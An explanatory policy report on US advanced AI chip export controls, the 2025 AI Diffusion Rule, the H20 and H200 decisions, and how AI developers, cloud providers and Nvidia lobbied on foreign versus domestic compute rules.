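# AI developers' support for chip export controls and their resistance to domestic compute rules

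## What are chip export controls and domestic compute rules?

Chip export controls are United States rules that require a company to obtain a government licence before it sends advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and administers them. Domestic compute rules put duties on AI developers or data centres inside the country once their computing use passes a set level. The largest American AI companies lobby on both. In 2025 some of them asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China and, often in the same filing, to relieve them of domestic rules.

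### Why governments regulate computing power

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Unlike chips, data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this makes compute the best point of intervention. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them, and inspectors can count them and work out what they can do. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government with power over one of those steps has power over the whole supply.

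Domestic regulators can use these properties just as trade officials can. Besides export controls, Sastry and colleagues discussed an international chip registry, mandatory reports of training compute from developers and cloud companies, and physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together. They disagreed among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and they warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power. Five of the nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, though the paper includes a note that no author's employer endorses it. People inside at least one leading AI company had therefore thought about both export controls and domestic rules for compute well before the 2025 filings.

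The case for targeting chips depends on a link between the amount of computing and what a model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, base their argument on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing to train it. Lower error tends to bring wider capabilities, which bring larger risks from misuse or unintended behavior. Training compute is also practical to regulate because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Because computing costs money, a rule tied to it also spares small firms.

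### FLOP, and what 10²⁶ of them takes

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running continuously at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

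The number 10²⁶ recurs in American policy, and the same arithmetic shows how much hardware it represents. Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. This estimate assumes that the developer gets 40% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds.

One chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

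Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for three months, or about 43,000 at 30% utilisation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in European law, needs about 3,200 H100s for the same period.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Setting one is hard because two trends have opposite effects. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about twenty months, so a threshold that once covered no one soon covers every leading developer. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament,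 and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this flexibility for regulators generally.

Critics doubt that training compute is the right measure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) pointed to models that were already useful for harmful activities but fell below the American threshold, though the European one covered them. It also objected that most commercial developers do not publish their training compute. There is also a dispute over what to count. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the later stages that refine a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving those stages out, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Their argument weakens as developers put more of their computing into the later stages.

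Even defenders of compute thresholds give them a limited role. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use them as a first filter to identify which models to examine. Tests of the models themselves would then determine what happens next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats compute as an initial metric.

### How an export licence works

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by their technical specifications. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the buyer. The controls also cover many goods made abroad, which matters because Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan.

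A seller that needs a licence applies to BIS, which judges the application under a published review policy. The seller can expect a licence under a presumption of approval, while the outcome of case-by-case review depends on the details of the application. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, and some lawyers say it effectively bars the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). For advanced chips, that presumption has generally applied to a set of countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate.

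The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows most clearly how export controls work. The rule, dated 15 January 2026, moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips that score below 21,000 for "total processing performance" (TPP), a rating of computing speed, and that fall below a limit on how fast they exchange data with their memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported.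 An application without the required certification goes back to presumed denial.

BIS issued this rule without first seeking public comment, as the 2018 Act permits. That freedom helps explain why the policy has changed so often.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The current controls date from 7 October 2022. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified them by saying that China used advanced chips for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Nvidia then made versions of its best chips for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to keep them just under the limits. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical test and extended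 the controls to more countries and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. The new test covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In August BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in exchange for 25%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is six times as powerful as the H20.

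The government collects the 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for compulsory testing in the United States, because the 2018 Act forbids fees in connection with licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the tariff avoids either prohibition.

Sales did not immediately follow permission. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). But the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from a House committee cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (November 2026). The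 figure does not establish whether all of these chips were as fast as an H100. If they were, they would supply about 28 training runs of the size worked out above.

Policy then changed direction again. Nvidia told investors in late 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defence policy act (the NDAA), which Congress had not yet passed.

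### What a domestic compute rule requires

A finished or planned training run usually triggers domestic compute rules, which mostly require developers to share information and take precautions. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, share safety test results and report how they protected the trained model from theft. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and also requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Other rules could require developers to publish a safety plan or undergo an outside audit, and American states have taken up thresholds of their own.

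These duties are lighter than an export control in one respect: a developer that crosses the threshold must report it or take some other required step but can normally go on training, while an exporter whose application fails cannot ship. The two kinds of rule also operate at very different scales. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that rents more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the worked example's assumptions, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison is rough, since the export rule measures capacity and also covers computing used to run finished models for users.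 Still, an American developer could run a cluster many times larger without coming near the old federal reporting threshold.

### Three kinds of company

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train the most capable general-purpose models. They need enormous numbers of chips, compete with Chinese developers who want the same chips, and are the companies that a domestic training threshold would cover. Chip vendors, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design and sell the hardware. They lose customers directly under export controls, while a duty on training runs affects them only through their buyers. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent out computing in their data centres. Many of those centres are abroad, so export rules for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates can matter a good deal to a cloud provider even if it sells nothing in China.

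Several companies belong to more than one group. Google trains leading models, rents out computing and designs its own AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon are mainly cloud providers, but both also train models and design chips, and both have invested heavily in frontier developers. Developers can also share cloud providers' concerns. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal report of November 2026, lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that tighter export rules could hurt, because both are trying to build data centres overseas.

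### The claim, and four questions inside it

A common suspicion in debate about these companies is that they support limits on other countries' computing while resisting rules on their own. This claim, called the asymmetry in this report, has to be tested company by company. A company fits only if it has requested or defended chip controls and has also opposed domestic obligations that computing would trigger. Silence on either issue is not enough evidence, and neither is a trade association's letter that the company did not sign.

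Comments filed in March 2025 for the White House's AI Action Plan made it plausible that AI developers support chip export controls but resist domestic compute rules. In a roundup of the comments, Just Security found concern about China in nearly every submission and calls to strengthen the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in most. OpenAI and Google also asked for federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Anthropic pressed for action against chip smuggling, but it also asked for domestic oversight, in the form of a government institute with statutory authority to test AI models for national security risks.

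Much of the confusion comes from treating four separate policy questions as a single question. One of them is whether Chinese buyers may have advanced American chips, and how advanced those chips may be. The H20 and H200 decisions were about this question, and the interests of chip vendors and model developers conflict most sharply over it.

Until November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* describes. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the next administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it only when it issued a new rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule added licence requirements for Indonesia,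 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A company can want China cut off from chips and still object to licences for its own data centres in Singapore. Google's 2025 filing complained of the burden that the Diffusion Rule put on American cloud providers, which doesn't show what Google thinks of chip sales to China.

Domestic compute thresholds raise the question of whether large training runs should create legal duties and, if so, which ones. A company may accept a duty to publish a safety plan but oppose a mandatory audit, or accept both but object to the amount of compute that triggers them.

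Federal preemption concerns whether states or the federal government make the rules. Companies can support it for different reasons, since one may want a single binding national standard in place of fifty state laws and another may want only voluntary arrangements. In 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, while Google asked for a unified national framework for frontier models. How far either request counts as resistance to domestic rules depends on what the federal law would put in place of the state laws.

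## How did developers and cloud companies respond to the AI Diffusion Rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In those four months, Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the rule, OpenAI asked for a looser version, and Nvidia and the large cloud companies opposed its central limits or the whole rule. Very little of the argument concerned chips for China, because the rule did not change the existing controls on China.

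### How the rule divided the world

US officials based the earlier controls on the assumption that even a small number of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. The Diffusion Rule dealt instead with large clusters in countries that the US government did not treat as adversaries. Officials feared that chips or a trained model would leak from those countries to China, and they pointed to Chinese companies that had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. They also saw a drawback to being too strict, since American developers might need to build large clusters abroad.

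The rule put countries into three groups, which companies soon called tiers. The first tier was the United States and eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company based in the first tier could buy chips for use there without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them on to anyone outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model above 10²⁶ operations. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in this tier. The third tier was Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, where licence applications were still presumed to be denied. Every other country was in the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

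A middle-tier buyer could get chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP (BIS's measure of chip performance) a year without a licence. It could apply for a licence to buy more, and BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for that country reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would refuse applications beyond the cap. A government that gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%.

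Data-centre operators that wanted more chips could apply to become "validated end users", which required an intensive application and compliance with strict rules on cybersecurity, staff and suppliers. A national validated end user then received its own allowance in each country where it operated, and the allowance rose over time. The limits were measured in total processing performance (TPP), and one H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800.

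| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

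BIS set the operators' allowances about a year, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The country cap was looser than it looks, because chips for a validated operator did not count against it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Several national operators could also work in the same country, so Malaysia could have held several hundred thousand H100s by 2027 if the operators had passed BIS's checks. The cap applied to everybody else. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s, the whole cap, would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, on the assumptions used earlier. In January 2025, few countries outside the first tier had a buyer that wanted so many chips, but some of their governments hoped to have one.

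### The 7% limit on cloud companies

The large American cloud companies fell under a different part of the rule. A company headquartered in the first tier could apply for universal validated status, a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In exchange, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

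A company that owns the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 across the middle tier. Reaching the 7% limit in three countries would use 21 points of the 25% limit for the tier, leaving at most 4% for a fourth country. A company with 200,000 H100s could put only 14,000 in Malaysia, and it would need about 714,000 in total to place 50,000 there.

Because the limits were percentages, they let the largest companies place the most chips abroad and most constrained a company with relatively few chips and one very large foreign project. Such a company might have avoided the problem through national validated status, which companies from almost any country could apply for "with certain limitations". The limits applied to whoever owned the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rented most of their computing from cloud companies in early 2025, so the limits would have affected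 them mainly through their suppliers.

### The control on closed models

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would deny applications by default for destinations outside the first tier. BIS argued that weights are easy to copy, and that a thief who obtained them once could spread them everywhere and remove the developer's safeguards.

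Exceptions softened the control considerably. Companies headquartered in first-tier countries could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they followed security rules, so an American developer could still run its model in a Malaysian data centre. Customers anywhere could still use models through online services. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, on the reasoning that people had little reason to steal a model weaker than one they could already download.

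One condition barred validated operators from training a controlled model outside the first tier without permission from BIS, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a private website that republishes American trade regulations. The condition allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25% of the original training operations. An American developer that wanted to train its next large closed model at a validated operator's site in the Gulf would therefore have faced a compute threshold in export law.

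### Anthropic asked for a stricter rule

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (filed 29 April 2025) urged the Commerce Department to preserve and strengthen the rule, and to keep the compliance dates even while officials revised it. The company argued that a pause would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips through third countries.

Several of the April filing's proposals repeated ones that Anthropic (2025) had made on 6 March for the White House's AI Action Plan. The March filing had also asked for controls on the H20 chip. Both filings asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls and for a lower cap on small orders. Both also proposed requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Each country would agree to align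 its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The April filing added that the agreement should also address remote access from China.

Anthropic suggested that countries with strong data-centre security should be able to move up a tier and receive more chips. On balance, its requests would still have tightened the rule. It also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, which would have controlled the kind of product it sells. The exception for first-tier companies would have limited the burden of that restriction on Anthropic.

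The security case rested on smuggling, and the evidence for it was uneven. One of Anthropic's examples was a South Korean operation that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. Those chips averaged about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they were not the ones used to train leading models. A Singaporean case involving $390 million of servers is much more relevant, as is the report Anthropic cited of smuggling networks that handled deals of over $100 million.

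Anthropic's other main argument was that chips and power equipment were too scarce for the industry to build data centres both in America and overseas in the near term. Without caps, the company wrote, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad, and within three to five years the United States might depend on other countries for its own computing. Harithas (2025) shared part of this worry in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, writing that data centres tend to go where power is cheap and financial incentives are available, and that some of those places are neither reliably aligned with Washington nor easy to insulate from Beijing.

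This argument for industrial policy applies to Poland as much as to Malaysia, and it matches a commercial interest that Anthropic shared with every American developer. If chips are scarce, a developer in California may be able to rent a chip that cannot go to Warsaw, and Anthropic's comment described American laboratories as short of computing power. The argument may still be right, but from this comment alone, it is hard to separate the rule's benefits to national security from its benefits to Anthropic.

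### OpenAI wanted more countries in the first tier

In OpenAI's 13 March filing for the AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed keeping the three tiers but changing which countries belonged in each. Countries would join the first tier if they committed to using AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens" and posed a relatively low risk of leaking chips. The middle tier would shrink to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China and its allies, and these countries would have a published route to the first tier.

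OpenAI also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". It listed this among the steps for the first tier, which had no country caps, so the request would matter for countries promoted to that tier. For the middle tier, OpenAI recommended measures "in addition to the steps above", which leaves unclear whether it wanted the caps removed there too. Its proposal would have let middle-tier buyers receive advanced chips if they met first-tier security standards and accepted further protections against diversion, such as mechanisms built into the hardware.

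The filing was at least as strict on China as the rule. Lehane wanted to keep the existing chip controls and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference (running finished models) and reinforcement learning, and to components used to make AI chips. He also proposed that the United States coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. He was less supportive than Anthropic of controls on model weights, writing that such controls, "if any," should not hinder sales of American models. In the same filing, he asked for relief from state AI laws.

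OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agreed on the third tier and agreed that countries should be able to earn better treatment, but they differed on the starting point. Under OpenAI's plan, Poland would probably have moved into the first tier, which had no cap, once it had made the required commitments. Under Anthropic's, it would have stayed in the second tier, still capped, until it had proved its controls.

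OpenAI was looking for places to build data centres. In May 2025 it announced a programme to help foreign governments develop them, and two weeks later it announced a large project with Oracle, Nvidia and others in the United Arab Emirates, which was in the rule's middle tier. OpenAI's March request fits those plans well, but it also fits the filing's stated aim of getting as much of the world as possible to build on American technology before China offered an alternative.

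### The cloud companies and Nvidia

In its March filing, Google endorsed the rule's national security goals but objected that it put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. The 7% limit is enough to explain the complaint, since Google rents out computing around the world and had announced a $2 billion investment in Malaysia in 2024. Google also trains leading models and might have gained, as Anthropic would have, from keeping chips in the United States, but in the filing it defended the interests of its cloud business.

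Microsoft's complaint was narrower. In a February 2025 blog post, its president, Brad Smith, accepted the rule's security standards for data centres but opposed its numerical limits. He argued that friends of the United States such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India should not be in the middle tier, because customers there would doubt whether American companies could supply them as they grew and would turn to Chinese ones. Microsoft had large commitments in middle-tier countries. In 2024 it put $1.5 billion into G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and promised $2.2 billion for Malaysia.

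Oracle and Nvidia wanted the rule withdrawn. Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck attacked it in January, before BIS had published it, as destructive overreach that would regulate ordinary cloud computing and hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Three months earlier, Oracle had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Oracle was the smallest of the four large American cloud providers, so a limit set as a percentage of a company's total computing was a particular threat to a project of that size.

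Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule misguided on the day BIS announced it and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia sells to every kind of customer that the rule restrained, but its sales might not have fallen in the short run. If Anthropic was right that demand exceeded supply, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to American buyers instead. In the long run, it stood to lose the many smaller customers who make it less dependent on a handful of American cloud providers, and to face competitors in markets it could no longer fully supply.

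The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include chip vendors and cloud providers, called for the rule's withdrawal. This shows that most of the industry opposed the rule, though Microsoft's own post was more favourable to parts of it.

### How much could slip through the small-order exemption?

Anthropic's most specific criticism was of the exemption for small orders. In March, it said the exemption let orders of fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, go ahead without review or counting against a country's cap.

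The limit applied to each final owner's total purchases from all sellers in a calendar year, not to each order. A company that split a purchase of 17,000 chips into ten orders of 1,700 would have broken the rule with the second order. At best, it could legally have bought 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January.

Ten separate buyers were another matter. If a smuggler set up ten companies, each with its own allowance, the arithmetic is simple:

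10 buyers × 1,700 = 17,000 H100s, for about $400 million

19 buyers × 1,700 = 32,300 H100s, for about $760 million

30 buyers × 1,700 = 51,000 H100s, for about $1.2 billion

Nineteen buyers would have held enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months, if someone combined the chips in one cluster. Thirty would have held more than the cap for an entire country. The Singaporean case that Anthropic cited involved servers worth roughly ten buyers' allowances, so smuggling on this scale was plausible. The scheme would have required shell companies in third countries, and Anthropic had also described how quickly Chinese firms set these up.

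The rule contained some obstacles to abuse of the exemption. The exemption excluded companies with headquarters or a parent in China, sales through distributors and resale within the destination country. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the exporter had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments totaling more than 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A cluster of new companies buying up to the limit would have shown up in these records. But BIS could receive the certificates after the chips had shipped, and its staff would still have had to notice the pattern.

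There was a good case for such an exemption. A university, hospital group or small cloud company needs a few hundred chips, and even 1,700 H100s would take more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Requiring a license for every such purchase worldwide would slow harmless trade and occupy officials who could be looking for smugglers. Anthropic accepted that the threshold served legitimate commerce, and it never proposed its own number, leaving that to the government's End-User Review Committee. A lower limit would have forced smugglers to run more front companies, but it would also have meant more paperwork for honest buyers. Neither Anthropic nor BIS published an estimate comparing the two effects.

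### An argument about third countries

Most of the companies' demands concerned what data centres in countries such as Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates could buy. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked in writing for strict controls on China. Google and Microsoft objected to the rule's treatment of cloud providers and allies. Nvidia was the clear exception because it also wanted access to the Chinese market.

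Both sides still cited China to justify their positions. Anthropic argued that capping chip exports to third countries would keep chips from reaching China, while Microsoft and Oracle argued that the caps would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. Which of them was right depended largely on whether China had enough good chips to sell.

Anthropic's evidence on that point was fairly strong for 2025. Anthropic said in its comment that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had half the computing per watt of Nvidia's GB200, and cited an estimate that only a fifth of the earlier 910B chips were made without defects. A country that had reached its cap could not easily have turned to Huawei for 50,000 more chips that year. Microsoft was arguing about the longer term, when customers choose a supplier to build around for a decade and may remember who rationed them. The figures for 2025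 do not settle that question, and a cap lasting until 2027 would have been in force while Huawei was trying to catch up.

### The rule ends before it takes effect

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date and five days after OpenAI and Microsoft executives testified at a Senate hearing, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the agency told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. BIS said, as the cloud companies had, that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips and against letting American chips train Chinese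 AI models, so the easing for third countries did not extend to China.

Nvidia welcomed the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade fair in Taipei the following week that the rule's assumptions had proved fundamentally flawed. Anthropic had asked for the opposite two weeks before the announcement. Its proposal on small orders became moot in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers again needed no licence.

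BIS never enforced the rule, but a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the requirement that American operators keep half of their computing power in the United States. The copy also set out separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. An American company operating there could ask BIS to add it to a list of approved entities, and the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the company could receive advanced chips without a licence.

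## Why did chip vendors and model developers fight over sales to China in 2025?

A chip vendor gains from a new customer, whether in Texas or Shenzhen, because the extra demand supports its prices and makes it less dependent on any one buyer. But a sale to China can hurt an American model developer in two ways. The chips may go to a competing Chinese laboratory, and if the factories are already full, the sale may reduce the supply the developer was waiting for. The AI Diffusion Rule had partly obscured this conflict of interests, because cloud providers and vendors both wanted to do business in countries such as Malaysia. Sales to China exposed it, and by November 2025 some of Nvidia's largest customers were backing a bill to restrict its exports.

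### Why the H20 mattered

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within limits that mainly measured how fast a chip does arithmetic. That speed matters most in the initial training of a model, while running a finished model depends much more on memory.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 80 billion weights of one byte each, or 80 gigabytes. The H20's memory can deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, and the H100's about 3,350. For a single user, the highest possible speeds are:

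H20: 4,000 ÷ 80 = 50 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 80 ≈ 42 tokens a second

The H100 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, but that doesn't help when memory speed is the bottleneck. In initial training, a chip processes many tokens each time it reads the model's weights, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the H20 is much slower. Companies that serve many users at once can also process many requests with each reading of the weights, which restores some of the H100's advantage.

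In its March 2025 filing for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to control exports of the H20. The company conceded that the chip was worse than the H100 for initial training but said that it excelled at generating text, which had become part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a task that suits the H20, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones.

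Anthropic cited press reports that Nvidia had shipped a million H20 chips to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and that Chinese firms had then ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion. Export controls on the H20 would have hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so asking for them served the company's commercial interest as well as its stated security aim.

### The April ban and the quarrel over smuggling

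On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the speed at which it reads its memory), its speed of communication with other chips, or a combination of the two. This test was close to the one that Anthropic's argument implied, though the filing does not show that Anthropic influenced officials. Officials said they were concerned that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a think tank claimed that Tencent had installed H20s in a data centre where it trained a large model, which probably broke earlier limits on chips for supercomputers. The licence requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 (Fortune, 2025).

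In the quarter when the ban took effect, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion of them, and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. The charge helps explain why Nvidia fought so hard. In a shortage, it could sell its best chips to Americans instead of foreigners, but few Americans wanted the H20, which it had weakened for China.

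Three weeks after the ban, Anthropic publicised its comment on the Diffusion Rule. Its examples of smuggling included processors hidden in a prosthetic baby bump and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" and said that nobody smuggled large, heavy and sensitive electronics that way. Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic stood by its comment and replied that national security mattered more than any single company's interest.

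Both incidents were real. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* reports that Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters, and that a woman tried to enter China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly. But the Intel parts were ordinary computer processors, and 70 cards would make no difference to a laboratory that trains large models. Nvidia was wrong to treat the stories as inventions but right that they revealed little about the trade in AI servers. The Singaporean server case in the same comment was much better evidence, but Nvidia's published reply addressed only the lobster and false-belly stories.

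### The summer reversal

In July, US officials began reviewing applications to sell the H20. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that the deal giving the government 15% of the proceeds followed a meeting between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Anthropic objected to the sales that month in its response to the AI Action Plan. It acknowledged that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But it argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei could not make enough chips, so Nvidia's sales would relieve a severe shortage in China. Anthropic added that American sales would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

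Nvidia wanted to sell China newer chips than the H20. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the company was still asking to sell China its newest generation of chips, Blackwell, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. She also said H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

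They fell far short of that. Nvidia's annual report put revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. At the 2024 price of roughly $12,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 H20s, compared with a million in 2024. One early obstacle was that officials had not published rules for paying the 15%. By November, Nvidia was blaming geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. The reversal that alarmed Anthropic therefore put few additional H20s into Chinese data centres.

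### Altman's doubts

In March, OpenAI asked for strict controls on China, including an extension to chips for running models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded much less sure of them at a dinner with reporters on 14 August (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*). When a reporter asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer graphics chips reached China, Altman replied, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He suggested that the government might control the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or find other workarounds. *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (Newsio, 2025), which reproduces a CNBC report, gives his remarks at length.

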